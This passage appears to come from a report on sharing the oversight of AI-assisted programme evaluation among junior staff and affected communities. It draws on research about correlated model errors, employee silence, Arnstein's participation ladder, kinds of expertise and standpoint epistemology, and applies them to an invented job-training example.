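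Replacing the human reviewers with more models doesn't solve the problem. *Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems* cites a finding that different language models often agree on a wrong answer. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers that were each right 70% of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases, but with a correlation of 0.5 between the underlying variables that determined their answers, all 14 were wrong in about 1.5% of cases.

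However, people who use the same AI don't always share more errors. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, measured how much people's mistakes overlapped. The score was 47.1 without AI and 25.7 with AI help during the task. People who had that help were also more accurate and gained more from pooling their diagnoses. A good model can correct mistakes that people would otherwise make together. The model in the job-training example would have the opposite effect, because it is wrong about the same refusals that the lead is likely to misread.

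### How working teams divide the checking

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) shows how experts can lose influence over a team's evaluation of an AI system without anyone deciding to exclude them. The researchers followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The first author joined the team, observed 70.8 hours of its work, and interviewed the three developers and the teaching experts who advised them.

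The developers knew they couldn't define good teaching advice themselves. They held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, to revise the criteria an LLM judge would apply. The experts compared the judge's scores with their own and tried to clarify the criteria where the scores differed. But they couldn't test how new wording would change the scores, so they made mostly minor edits. Some found it hard to remember that they were evaluating the criteria rather than the chatbot.

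The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but this proved too tedious, so the developers took over. They were confident that the workshops had taught them how the experts would judge, and they adjusted the LLM judge until its rankings came closer to the human ones. They also decided which criteria mattered, and doubted any criterion on which most scores were perfect. The experts no longer judged the chatbot, and all that remained of their role was their earlier edits to its criteria. Each step saved time and seemed reasonable. Szymanski and colleagues studied only one team, and they did not measure whether the developers' ratings were worse than the experts' would have been.

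*Collaborating with AI as a Team Member in Qualitative Research Analysis* (Barnard, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar drift towards separate work. It covers six projects at Stby, the design research agency where Barnard, Han and colleagues work, which analyses interviews in much the same way as programme evaluators do. Before AI, the whole team looked for themes together, but in several of these projects individual researchers worked through the material with a chatbot instead. Some found this isolating, and they had more difficulty verifying the output when they had done only part of the fieldwork. The team concluded that AI worked best when combined with conversation among the researchers.

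Stby tried to restore that joint work by having colleagues write prompts together and discuss the answers on a shared screen. Barnard and colleagues found this useful but cumbersome, because most chatbots are designed for one user at a time. They are reporting on their own agency, which encourages AI use. They also did not compare the accuracy of joint and solo analysis, so their account is better evidence of how AI changes a team's habits than of which habits produce better findings.

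The best-known study of juniors and AI raises doubts about their judgment. In July and August 2023, Kellogg and colleagues interviewed 78 Boston Consulting Group consultants with one or two years' experience who had just used GPT-4 to advise a fictional clothing company. According to MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues*, the researchers asked whether using AI might cause difficulties with managers, and how to deal with those difficulties.

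The juniors wanted to train users to validate the AI's results, while experts preferred models that link to their sources. The juniors also proposed that managers review their prompts and the AI's responses, as MIT Sloan's *No shortcuts for Generative AI Upskilling* (2024) reports. The researchers thought such ideas relied too much on changing people's routines within one project, and too little on system design or firm policy. VentureBeat's *Harvard, MIT and Wharton research reveals pitfalls of relying on junior staff* quotes the paper's conclusion that the juniors' tactics ran counter to expert advice at the time. The Decoder's *Study shows junior staff are not necessarily good AI teachers* adds that the juniors weren't necessarily wrong and seemed to understand the basic pitfalls.

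This is a good reason not to let juniors write a firm's AI policy alone. It is weaker evidence about whether they can check an AI's work, because Kellogg's team asked for advice on managing risks and did not test whether anyone could find an error in a transcript. An interviewer can know that a participant meant "no" without knowing how a language model works. The interviews also can't show that managers would have given better advice.

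The experts' preference for changing the system is also useful for distributed oversight. For example, software that hides the AI's code until a reviewer has entered her own is more dependable than an instruction not to look. The researchers themselves recommended that firms set up ways to give feedback and report incidents, through which juniors could raise objections.

### Silence and shared responsibility

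Junior team members may notice an error and say nothing. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled having felt unable, at least once, to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, describe unspoken rules that keep people quiet, such as never embarrassing the boss in public and never raising a problem without solid data. An interviewer who sensed a refusal in someone's tone has little data to set against the model's accuracy figure of 97%.

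Senior staff can be part of the reason problems go unreported. According to MIT Sloan's account of Kellogg's study, juniors had trouble teaching seniors about earlier technologies mainly because the seniors felt their status was threatened. A lead who has praised a tool may feel the same when an interviewer finds fault with it.

Suppose that two of the three reviewers are juniors who report only half of the errors they notice, so each junior reports 30% of all errors. The team's detection rate falls from 93.6% to 80.4% if one objection is enough, and from 64.8% to 34.2% if two are necessary. The drop is larger under the two-objection rule because a nervous junior who speaks up still needs another reviewer to object. Blind coding reduces the problem because juniors can enter "not satisfied" before seeing any other answer, without having to contradict anyone.

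A classic experiment supports Helming and Marsh's warning that each reviewer may leave the problems to someone else. In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students heard over an intercom what they believed was another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Reviewing transcripts is far less urgent, but a reviewer who knows that two colleagues will read the same page may well read it less carefully.

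How much this matters depends on how many reviewers must object. If one objection is enough, three careless reviewers still catch more errors than one careful reviewer, as long as each catches at least 27% of them. If two must object, each has to catch at least 57%, so even a slight loss of attention cancels the benefit of having three reviewers.

A single owner can still answer for the report, as Helming and Marsh recommend, but each reviewer should sign for specific work, such as "all 40 dialect interviews, read before seeing the codes". This makes clear who should have noticed a particular error.

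### Time, authority and training

Juniors may also get the duty to check without the time or authority to do it properly. Three people would need a total of 300 hours to each read all 400 interviews, or 30 hours to each read the 40 dialect interviews. AI doesn't automatically free this time. Stby's researchers felt overloaded by material that arrived faster than they could absorb it, and their schedules seemed tighter than before. If a manager adds checking to a full workload, juniors will probably skim.

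Zhou and colleagues automate less where an AI mistake would do more damage to the analysis or be harder to verify. In their survey work, the model coded individual comments largely on its own, while a researcher developed the final themes. That researcher had the final say, so their workflow isn't distributed oversight, but a team could use the same principle to decide which codes need three readers.

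The budget also has to include time for checking. Sagmeister estimates that AI could reduce an evaluation meant for learning to 50 to 65 days of external work, but would use many of the saved days to help organisations act on the findings. Junior team members will get few of the saved days unless the contract sets some aside for review.

A junior team member who has checking duties but no authority may be worse off than one with no checking duties. If her objections are ignored and her name is on the review, she shares the blame for errors she reported. The log of disagreements gives her some protection, as does the right to have someone else decide when the lead refuses a correction.

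The concern about skill is more convincing. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Kirsten, Buckmann et al., 2025) cites research that found early-career researchers more open to AI in qualitative analysis than their experienced colleagues. That research suggests that experienced researchers are cautious partly because they understand how much interpretation depends on context. A team of only junior reviewers might therefore miss problems that an experienced evaluator would suspect, which is a reason to include both.

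But experienced evaluators developed much of their judgment by reading raw material as juniors. Barnard and colleagues worry that juniors will lose this training. At Stby, AI now finds supporting quotes and suggests themes, tasks that once taught interns how to handle a dataset. If juniors see only the model's summaries, they may never learn to recognise a bad one, and in ten years the profession could have fewer leads who can.

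Barnard and colleagues propose "co-prompting", in which a junior and a senior guide the AI's analysis together. The junior practises judging the AI's output, and the senior's assumptions are open to question too. Barnard and colleagues call this promising but give no evidence yet of what juniors learn from it. The pair may also work too far from the transcripts, since they can discuss the AI's themes without reading a whole interview. Blind coding would give juniors more direct practice. An interviewer who codes 20 transcripts before seeing the model's answers has to read all of them, and the same work gives the team an independent check.

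## What it means for an affected community to take part

Participatory oversight would give the people whom an evaluation describes some power over it. An affected community takes part to the extent that its members hold powers the team has to respect. This definition is stricter than common usage, which also covers much weaker arrangements such as filling in a questionnaire. The same test applies here as inside the team. If a participant objects to the code assigned to her interview, the team must change it or give her a reason that she can see and answer.

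### Ladders and dimensions

The best-known account of participation as power comes from city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Arnstein defined participation as a redistribution of power to people excluded from political and economic life. She had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. Her ladder has eight rungs, shown here with invented equivalents from the job-training evaluation.

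| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | In the job-training evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Participants sit on a committee that exists to endorse the evaluation |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Participants who complain get a workshop on their attitude to work |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | A leaflet explains that a model will code the interviews |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The team asks for views on the codes and promises nothing |
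| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two participants, picked by the team, advise a panel of ten |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Participants and evaluators negotiate the codes |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Participants hold most seats on the panel that approves the codes |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A participants' organisation runs the evaluation |

At the middle levels of participation, people hear and speak, but nobody has to act on what they say. In Providence, residents asked why a plan put four small playgrounds in a white district and two in a black one. An official replied with a technical account of land costs that most of them couldn't follow, and they endorsed the plan. People could likewise stop questioning an AI-assisted evaluation after being told that it is 97% accurate.

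Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither residents nor officials form a single bloc. She also noted that officials can hire residents at any rung, whether to use their skills or to keep them quiet, so a paid job is weak evidence that a resident has power.

In 1998, J. Bradley Cousins and Elizabeth Whitmore described participation in programme evaluation using three dimensions, which AcaWiki's *Framing participatory evaluation* summarises. The first is who controls decisions, which can range from the researchers to the practitioners. The second is who takes part, from only the main users of the findings to every legitimate group. The third is how deeply they take part. These dimensions distinguish giving a few people a lot of power from giving many people a little, which a single ladder can't do. Participation in the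 job-training evaluation would be deep but narrow if three trainees shared control from start to finish, and broad but shallow if all 400 were invited to comment on the draft.

In this framework, control covers technical decisions about an evaluation, but not whether or when to start one. Trainees could, for example, write every interview question and still be unable to refuse the evaluation.

The people who take part may also not be the affected community. BetterEvaluation describes two streams in Cousins and Whitmore's paper, a practical one that aims to solve problems and a transformative one that aims at empowerment. Global Family Research Project's *Participatory Evaluation Enhancing Evaluation Use and Organizational Learning Capacity* takes the practical approach. Researchers share control with a limited number of practitioners, who take part in unusual depth so that the findings will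 be more useful. A team could follow this approach with the managers of the training course and never ask a trainee about the method. *The Politics and Consequences of Including Stakeholders in International Development Evaluation* criticizes how loosely the field uses the word *participatory*, so a reader has to ask who took part.

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) ask why an AI design project needs participation, what participants can influence, who takes part and in what form. The answers range from consulting people, to including them in discussion, to collaborating with them, to letting them own the process. The question of what participants can influence matters most for oversight because it covers whether to use AI at all.

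Delgado and colleagues used these questions to analyze 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. Only eight projects involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose. In 74, the project leads chose most or all of the participants, and only 18 papers described meeting the same people more than once. No project let participants decide against using AI, though this is partly because Delgado and colleagues had searched for AI projects. They don't think every project should hand over ownership, but they want project leaders to specify how much power they are offering.

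### Annotation, user testing and consultation

Many people contribute to evaluations without having any say over them. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) discusses a criterion for when annotation, the labelling or rating of examples, is participatory. Under this criterion, the annotators must have authority over how the problem is framed, for example by defining the categories. Someone who rates images on dimensions that researchers chose does not meet it.

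Community members can make an evaluation more accurate without having a say in what it measures. Suppose the job-training team pays five dialect speakers to recode the 40 dialect interviews as "satisfied" or "not satisfied". They fix all 12 errors, and the share coded as satisfied falls from 90% to 60%. That is a large improvement, and the team should probably pay for it, but the recoders can't object that the two codes miss what matters. If participants instead wrote the codes themselves and the model applied them badly, they would have shaped the evaluation, but its figures would still be wrong.

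The same rating task may or may not count as participation, depending on who set the standard. The community-scorers project worked with three organisations that represent disabled people, two in Kenya and one in the United States, on how they want AI-generated images to portray them. In each, a community lead worked with members to build a library of 400 photographs, sorted by themes that mattered to them, and then rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5. A crowdworker could do the same rating, but the lead was applying a standard that the community had set. The researchers still chose the image generators and removed truly offensive images before the leads saw them, so the communities had more authority over what good representation means than over how to measure it.

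Authority over framing is a good test for annotation, but it is too narrow to define participation in all oversight. It would exclude a trainee who has no say over the codes but has a right to have her own interview recoded. That right gives her real power because the team has to act on her correction, whereas it can outvote or discard an annotator's label.

In user testing, patients who try a medical chatbot may show its developers that an answer is confusing, but the developers usually decide whether to change it. Consultation asks for opinions more openly, but people's answers depend on what they think they can get. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers put small playgrounds high on their wish lists. Most did not know their options and assumed that a small request was most likely to be granted. They might have answered differently had they known that free prepaid health insurance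 was possible.

Some projects, such as Collective Constitutional AI, are harder to classify because the public helped write the rules but the developers decided how to handle disagreement. The AI company Anthropic invited about 1,000 US adults to propose rules for a language model and vote on them. According to *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024), the developers kept the rules that drew high agreement and dropped the controversial ones, such as those about whether to put individual or collective good first.

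### What a community could decide at each stage

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* that evaluations of generative AI typically involve people only at the end, to rate outputs. They instead separate defining a concept from building the instrument that measures it, so people can decide what makes an image of their culture appropriate without knowing how a model will score it. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that frontline workers and community members rarely have the power to help design AI measures. He urged teams to involve people who know the field while still defining "success".

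In the job-training evaluation, participants could make decisions at all seven stages, beginning with the choice of question. Besides asking whether the training helped people find work, they might ask whether the jobs lasted or whether the course was worth the weeks without pay. They could also decide whether a model should read their interviews at all.

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, offer a way to turn such concerns into things evaluators can observe. They would consult people who make decisions about an AI system, people who use the findings or are affected by them, and people whom the criteria may help or harm. In their example of a rail operator's hiring tool, someone asks whether the tool shifts liability to frontline workers, and the evaluators then list accountability among the things to measure. Holmes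 et al. allow a language model to stand in for some of these conversations when time is short, but say that learning about informal workarounds and time pressure usually requires talking to people.

Participants could then set the criteria. They might want to replace "satisfaction" with separate judgments on the teaching, the usefulness of the course and how staff treated them. When the team gathers data, participants could choose the interview language and limit who keeps the recordings.

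At the coding stage, dialect speakers could write the rule for telling a polite refusal from approval, and each participant could check the code assigned to her own interview. At the scoring stage, transcripts can't settle whether a course deserves a good rating when 16 of its 40 dialect speakers were dissatisfied. Participants could set a minimum that the course must reach for every group.

Outsiders can misinterpret accurate data. Arnstein describes planners in Denver who saw that local shops overcharged poor residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shops also gave credit and were often the only place to cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. In the job-training case, a team might read the 16 dissatisfied answers as a lack of motivation when in fact the trainees could not follow the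 teacher.

Finally, participants could require the team to print their objections in the report and to produce a version of it that they can read. If they join only at this point, they can dispute what the 60% means, but it is too late to ask a different question in the 400 interviews.

### The surface layer

None of these decisions changes how a company built the model that codes the interviews. Suresh and colleagues call such general-purpose systems foundation models, and argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far communities can shape them. The companies that control most of these models have little incentive to share that control. People also struggle to judge a model meant for every purpose. A teacher can say a good deal about the risks of a tutoring tool in her own classroom, but much less about whether a model should value respect above clarity. People would have the same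 difficulty judging a general-purpose model from a public or open-source developer.

Suresh and colleagues would therefore add two layers above the foundation. Bodies like charities, unions or local governments would control the "subfloor", which contains shared data, rules and audits for one field, such as health care. The "surface layer" is a particular tool in a particular place, where the people it affects help decide whether and how to use the model.

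In one of their examples, which resembles the job-training case, patient organisations pool recordings of different accents and dialects, and developers use them to improve a shared speech-recognition model. People at each clinic then discuss whether they want the model to transcribe appointments. In programme evaluation, organisations of dialect speakers could similarly keep correctly coded interviews, with the speakers' consent, for evaluators to test models on. Participants in each programme would then not have to discover the problem of polite refusals themselves.

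Participants at the surface can't decide whether a company builds the model, what data it uses or where else it sells the product. Further training on local examples may help, but the adapted model inherits biases from the original. Participants can refuse the model, which Suresh and colleagues consider a legitimate outcome, but this keeps it out of only one evaluation. Organisations in the same field might bargain with a developer together, as Suresh and colleagues imagine news publishers and writers doing over copyright. But their case studies are hypothetical, and they acknowledge that dividing the work among three layers makes it less clear who is accountable for harm.

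### Where people take part in AI projects

Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, mapped 131 projects that develop, deploy or maintain AI systems. Each documents some way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions. The map therefore says nothing about how often people shape programme evaluations. A project can appear at several stages:

| Stage in the life of the AI system | Projects with participation | Share of 131 |
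|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

The low figures for training and development fit the idea of a participatory ceiling, although projects may document those stages less often. Mushkani classed the depth of participation as community-led in 39 projects, co-design in 26 and participatory governance in 22. Only six projects used public consultation, six used participatory audits and three used co-governance.

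This looks like far more influence than in the 80 papers, where people shaped the scope and purpose of only eight systems. Much of the difference probably comes from how the projects and papers were selected. Mushkani left out projects that did user testing without giving people influence over decisions, while Delgado and colleagues included research that used participatory techniques even if it gave participants little power. An entry under "problem formulation" also means only that people had a documented way to influence that stage, which may fall well short of a deciding vote.

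Mushkani warns against treating the map as a complete count of projects. The searches relied mainly on English- and German-language sources, and four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya) account for 71 of the 131 projects. A village group that governs its own data but has no website would not appear on the map.

### Ignored panels, refusals and spokespeople

Suppose the job-training team appoints an advisory panel of participants, who recommend dropping the code "satisfied". The lead evaluator thanks them but keeps the code. At the National Academies workshop, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology suggested advisory councils drawn from affected groups, but a council can have almost any amount of power. If the lead can ignore the panel without explanation, she has only consulted it, even if she takes its advice. The Denver residents changed a programme,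 but they depended on planners who were willing to listen.

A panel with a right to a written answer can question the evaluation but can't correct it. A panel with a binding vote on the codes can do both, and its members take part even when they are outvoted.

Some communities would rather not take part. Suresh and colleagues point out that governance takes time and energy that people may not want to give, especially if they already face disadvantage. Arnstein found neighbourhoods so tired of surveys that residents demanded a fee for interviews. Defining participation as having certain powers allows for this, because people can have a power without using it. Dialect speakers who know they can reopen a code may leave the checking to the interviewers, provided they can change their minds.

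The team can't treat the silence of people who miss the meeting as approval. They may not have heard about it, had to work that evening or expected the lead to ignore them. A trainee who wants to keep her interview out of the model can't do so by staying at home, so she needs another way to stop that use.

Delgado and colleagues interviewed a researcher who defended two hours of participation as better than nothing. They reply that it can be worse than nothing if it exploits people's effort or replaces something more serious. A team with only two hours to offer can at least call it consultation rather than participation.

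Most communities are too large for everyone to take part, so somebody has to speak for the rest. Delgado and colleagues found projects that relied on stand-ins, including technology company employees with backgrounds similar to those of the intended users, teachers playing children and actors playing patients. Arnstein describes an older version, in which officials gave board seats to a few hand-picked "worthy" poor people. These appointees answered to no constituency, and the other members could easily outvote them.

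The community-scorers project let one lead speak for each community, but only after the lead had built consensus among members. Even so, a lead's single rating can hide disagreement among them. Johnson and colleagues held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the UK and current or former residents of two Indian states. They treated participants as experts on their own experience and did not ask them to represent everyone who shared their identity. Under this approach, participants have no authority to settle criteria for anyone else.

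Suppose the job-training team picks a dialect speaker who finished the course and now works for the company that runs it. She may give excellent advice, but she should make decisions for the other dialect speakers only if they can choose her, hear what she has agreed to and replace her. She can then negotiate criteria on their behalf, because the evaluation will apply the same criteria to all of them. Each trainee should still keep the right to correct how their own interview is coded, because she can't say what another trainee meant.

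## Whose knowledge counts: credentials, experience and standpoint

Supporters of wider oversight often argue from what people know. (Whether people have a right to a say whatever they know is a separate question.) Their argument runs as follows:

1. An evaluation needs knowledge of how a programme or an AI system works in people's lives.
2. Affected people and junior field staff often have this knowledge when senior evaluators and AI models do not.
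3. Prejudice, or a lack of shared concepts, keeps evaluators from hearing it.
4. So affected people and junior staff should share in oversight.

Much of this knowledge is experiential, meaning that people gain it by living in a situation rather than by training. The argument supports giving power only to people who know something relevant, so its strength depends on who knows what.

### What outsiders fail to measure

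Robert Chambers, a British development scholar, made a well-known case for local knowledge in *Whose Reality Counts?* (1997). He argued that development professionals impose their own picture of poverty, usually one based on what they can count, on people whose lives are more varied. He also argued that their power keeps them from finding out that they are wrong, because people tell them what they want to hear.

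Chambers drew on a study by the economist N. S. Jodha, who compared life in two villages in Rajasthan, India, in the 1960s and the 1980s. The real income per head of 36 households had fallen by more than 5%. Jodha asked villagers how they judged whether a family was doing better, and they gave 38 criteria, such as depending less on a patron. The same households were better off, on average, on 37 of these. An evaluator with only the income figures would have reported that they were worse off.

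Some evaluations don't require first-hand experience. Tax records may be more reliable than interviews for finding out whether trainees' wages rose, and a mathematician can check an AI system's proof without consulting the system's users. Evaluators need first-hand knowledge most when the criteria concern people's experiences, such as whether a course was useful or whether a patient could follow a chatbot's advice.

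### Kinds of expertise

Formal qualifications are an unreliable guide to who has such knowledge. Collins and Evans (2002) argue in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that the people who contribute to technical decisions affecting the public should be specialists, with or without certificates. Their main example is the sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated the hills. The farmers knew the ecology of hill sheep and how rainwater behaved on the high ground, and they had long farmed near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. In some respects they knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice.

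Collins and Evans distinguish several abilities that the word "expert" usually lumps together:

| Ability | Meaning | Who might have it in the job-training evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory expertise | Enough skill to add something to a field | The analyst, in statistics |
| Interactional expertise | Enough understanding to talk usefully with people who have that skill | An interviewer who has spent weeks with dialect speakers |
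| Referred expertise | Past experience of contributing to a related field | A lead who coded interviews herself on earlier projects |
| Discrimination | Judging whom to believe from social knowledge rather than knowledge of the subject | Trainees who know how the course provider treated past complaints |

The Cumbrian farmers also had the last of these abilities. After years of dealing with the Sellafield authorities, they had learned to doubt what the authorities told them.

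*Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on the pair's later work, describes a much weaker kind of knowledge. "Beer-mat knowledge" is a fact that would fit on a beer mat and doesn't enable anyone to do anything. Knowing how a bishop moves, for example, doesn't make someone a chess player. Similarly, reading in a briefing that dialect speakers refuse politely does little to help a lead evaluator recognise a refusal in a transcript.

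Two groups of experts can combine their knowledge even if only one understands the other's field. The scientists had to learn enough about sheep farming to use the farmers' advice, but the farmers did not have to learn radiation science. Collins and Evans suggest that a sympathetic scientist could have put the farmers' case in terms that officials would have found harder to resist. In the job-training evaluation, an interviewer could present the trainees' case in this way.

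Distance from the work can also make people too sure of its results. Collins and Evans observe that scientists in the middle of a dispute keep hearing counter-arguments, while colleagues outside it read condensed accounts and consider the matter settled sooner. A lead who reads that a model is 97% accurate is also reading a condensed account, and may be too sure of the result for the same reason.

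AI models can lack local knowledge too. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao had language models code interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bengali hosts in Bangladesh. They found that the coding could lead to misleading conclusions because the models' errors were not random with respect to the characteristics of the people interviewed. The invented model that misread only dialect speakers made errors of this kind. A team can test whether a particular model has the problem, and a newer model may do better.

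### The limits of experience

Collins and Evans also wrote their paper to limit who counts as an expert. Once expertise no longer depends on a certificate, it becomes hard to say how far participation should extend, which they call the Problem of Extension. They point out that experience alone can't be the test, because a person may have huge experience of lying in bed without being an expert at it. They avoid the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that anybody might be an expert. In their view, people who are experts by experience belong to small specialist groups, like the sheep farmers. Everyone else, including scientists outside their own specialism, takes part as a citizen or stakeholder.

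This is a serious objection to the claim that "the community" knows best. Attending the course does not make a trainee an expert on whether it raised employment across the region. But the objection applies equally to a lead evaluator who has never worked with dialect speakers. Collins and Evans later described their theory as an argument against both relying too heavily on science and being unrestrainedly suspicious of experts.

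The limit Collins and Evans set is hard to apply to language. They say that everyone has enormous expertise in speaking a language, so it can't count as a specialist ability. But when nobody on an evaluation team speaks the dialect, a fluent speaker can do something the team can't. An ability that is common in a village may be rare in the evaluation office, where people decide on the codes. It seems more sensible to ask whether an ability is rare among the evaluators than whether it is rare in the population.

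### What a standpoint adds

Expertise in this sense doesn't explain why people at the bottom of a hierarchy might notice things that those at the top miss. Standpoint theorists try to explain it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, they hold that the social positions of women and other less privileged groups can become good starting points for inquiry, including inquiry into the powerful. The philosopher Sandra Harding argued that knowledge produced from the margins can be "less partial and distorted" because it is less likely to carry over the dominant group's unquestioned assumptions.

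Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, distinguishes social location from standpoint, two ideas that critics often confuse. A social location is a person's place in a system of power, which affects what she gets to see and the ideas she has for interpreting it. A standpoint is a critical understanding of that place and of how it affects what people know, and she has to work to develop it.

Wylie illustrates the advantages with Blanche, a Black domestic worker in a murder mystery by Barbara Neely. Blanche's rich white employers assume she is stupid and talk as if she weren't there, so she hears things that even relatives don't. She checks what she hears with other domestic workers. She also has no need to protect the family's good opinion of itself, so she can consider explanations that its members would rather avoid. Blanche is fictional, so her case isn't evidence about real evaluations,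 but trainees have similar advantages. They hear what a teacher says after the evaluators have left, and they can compare notes with people from earlier courses.

Wylie also explains how an account from a particular position can be objective. She treats objectivity as a set of virtues in a claim, including fit with the evidence, consistency and explanatory power, which nobody can maximise all at once. Evidence can be deep, as in a detailed account of one place, or broad enough to apply in many places. A dialect speaker may have deep evidence and a statistician broad evidence, so which of them knows better depends on the question. In the later *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, Wylie says that the difference experience makes to what people know depends on the problem or the domain.

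Critics object that experience can mislead people about causes, and Wylie largely agrees. She quotes the philosopher Uma Narayan, who argues that oppressed people know the daily workings of their oppression but may not know its origins, partly because oppression often denies them education. Workers in an export factory may know exactly how managers get more work out of them without knowing why the company moved the plant there from West Virginia. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, adds that some marginalised people sincerely accept the ideologies that oppress them, which would be hard to explain if their position automatically gave them better knowledge.

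Standpoint theorists reply that they never claimed marginalised people's knowledge is automatically superior, since people have to achieve a standpoint by working together to understand their situation. But if understanding comes from effort, a diligent evaluator might achieve it too, which seems to weaken the case for involving affected people. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, accept that outsiders can achieve it, but argue that marginalised people are still more likely to notice certain facts because the relevant events happen to them. A woman who uses a mobility scooter learns which buildings she can enter by trying to enter them. An evaluator could find out too, but in practice would have to ask someone who uses a scooter.

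Another objection is that members of a community disagree with each other. Tilton and Toole note that race and class change how women experience oppression, so women don't share a single social position. Dialect speakers don't either. A mother may say that the evening classes made the course useless to her, while a single man says they were the only reason he could attend. Harding thought such differences could be a resource rather than an obstacle. The evaluation team can learn from the two answers together who the timetable suits, which an average satisfaction score would hide. The team loses this information if it asks one person for the community's view.

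### Knowledge that goes unheard

People may share relevant knowledge with evaluators and still fail to influence the result. The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two reasons in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), whose title is her term for a wrong done to someone as a knower. One is testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives a speaker's word less credit because of a prejudice about who she is. For example, a lead evaluator who associates a dialect with poor schooling might dismiss a correction from someone who speaks it but accept the same correction from a graduate.

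Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in making sense of their experience. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after repeated advances from a professor. She applied for unemployment benefit but had no accepted term for her reason for leaving, and the authorities turned her down. Wood and other women then began to call such behaviour "sexual harassment".

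The codes "satisfied" and "not satisfied" leave a similar gap for the participant who liked the teacher but thought the course useless. Her case differs from Wood's because she understands her own opinion, but the evaluators have no category for it.

The model misread the refusals without holding a belief about whether the speakers were trustworthy, so its 12 errors are not in themselves testimonial injustice. The injustice would come later, if a participant objected and the lead trusted the model because she gave a dialect speaker's word little weight. People who expect this may not object. Tilton and Toole cite Kristie Dotson's finding that speakers whom others consider less credible often keep quiet.

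A listener can doubt a claim without being prejudiced. If a trainee says that the course helped nobody, but the records show that many people found work, it is reasonable to question the claim. Prejudice is hard to identify in a single case, but a commissioner could look for it by giving several leads the same objections with different names and job titles attached. Hiding every detail about the objector would go too far, because a statement such as "I grew up speaking this dialect" is evidence, though a job title such as "junior interviewer" usually isn't.

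This premise explains why consultation may not be enough. Interviewing more people can supply missing information, but a team that misjudges whom to believe will discount the new interviews in the same way. If participants have the power to reopen a code, somebody has to answer an objection that the lead would have ignored.

### Culturally responsive and Indigenous evaluation

Some programme evaluators have built their methods around these concerns. In culturally responsive evaluation, evaluators try to understand culture at every stage, from the first question to the final interpretation. They reflect on their own background and interpret the findings with participants. Young (2026) credits Hood, Hopson and Kirkhart, scholars of the approach, with the point that evaluation always reflects values, power and a view of the world. *Performing No More* (2026) similarly accuses mainstream evaluation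 of privileging "singular ways of knowing". Before anyone wrote the codes for the job-training project, a culturally responsive team would probably have asked dialect speakers how people refuse things.

Indigenous evaluation starts from an Indigenous people's own knowledge, values and authority, instead of adapting an outside method to their culture. A post from the American Evaluation Association (2025) describes it as a living practice rooted in Indigenous knowledge and stories, rather than a final report. Many of its practitioners also defend Indigenous data sovereignty, which UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) explains as a community's right to control all data that affects it. Researchers, governments and churches long collected data on Indigenous people without consent. Much of that material is now online, where companies are likely to gather it to train generative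 AI.

Evaluators have begun to apply these principles to AI. gLOCAL Evaluation Week's *From Data Sovereignty to Algorithmic Sovereignty*, a session with the Lunaape/Mohican evaluator Nicole Bowman, concerns Indigenous evaluation and AI. BCcampus' *FLO Workshop* (2026) invites teachers to judge generative AI by five Indigenous principles: respect, relevance, reciprocity, responsibility and relationships. Programme evaluators could use reciprocity to ask what participants get back when a model analyses their interviews. Sovereignty would also let a nation refuse to have a model analyse its data, even if the model would interpret every interview correctly. Because that right doesn't depend on knowing more than outsiders, the argument from knowledge supports only part of what Indigenous evaluators ask for.

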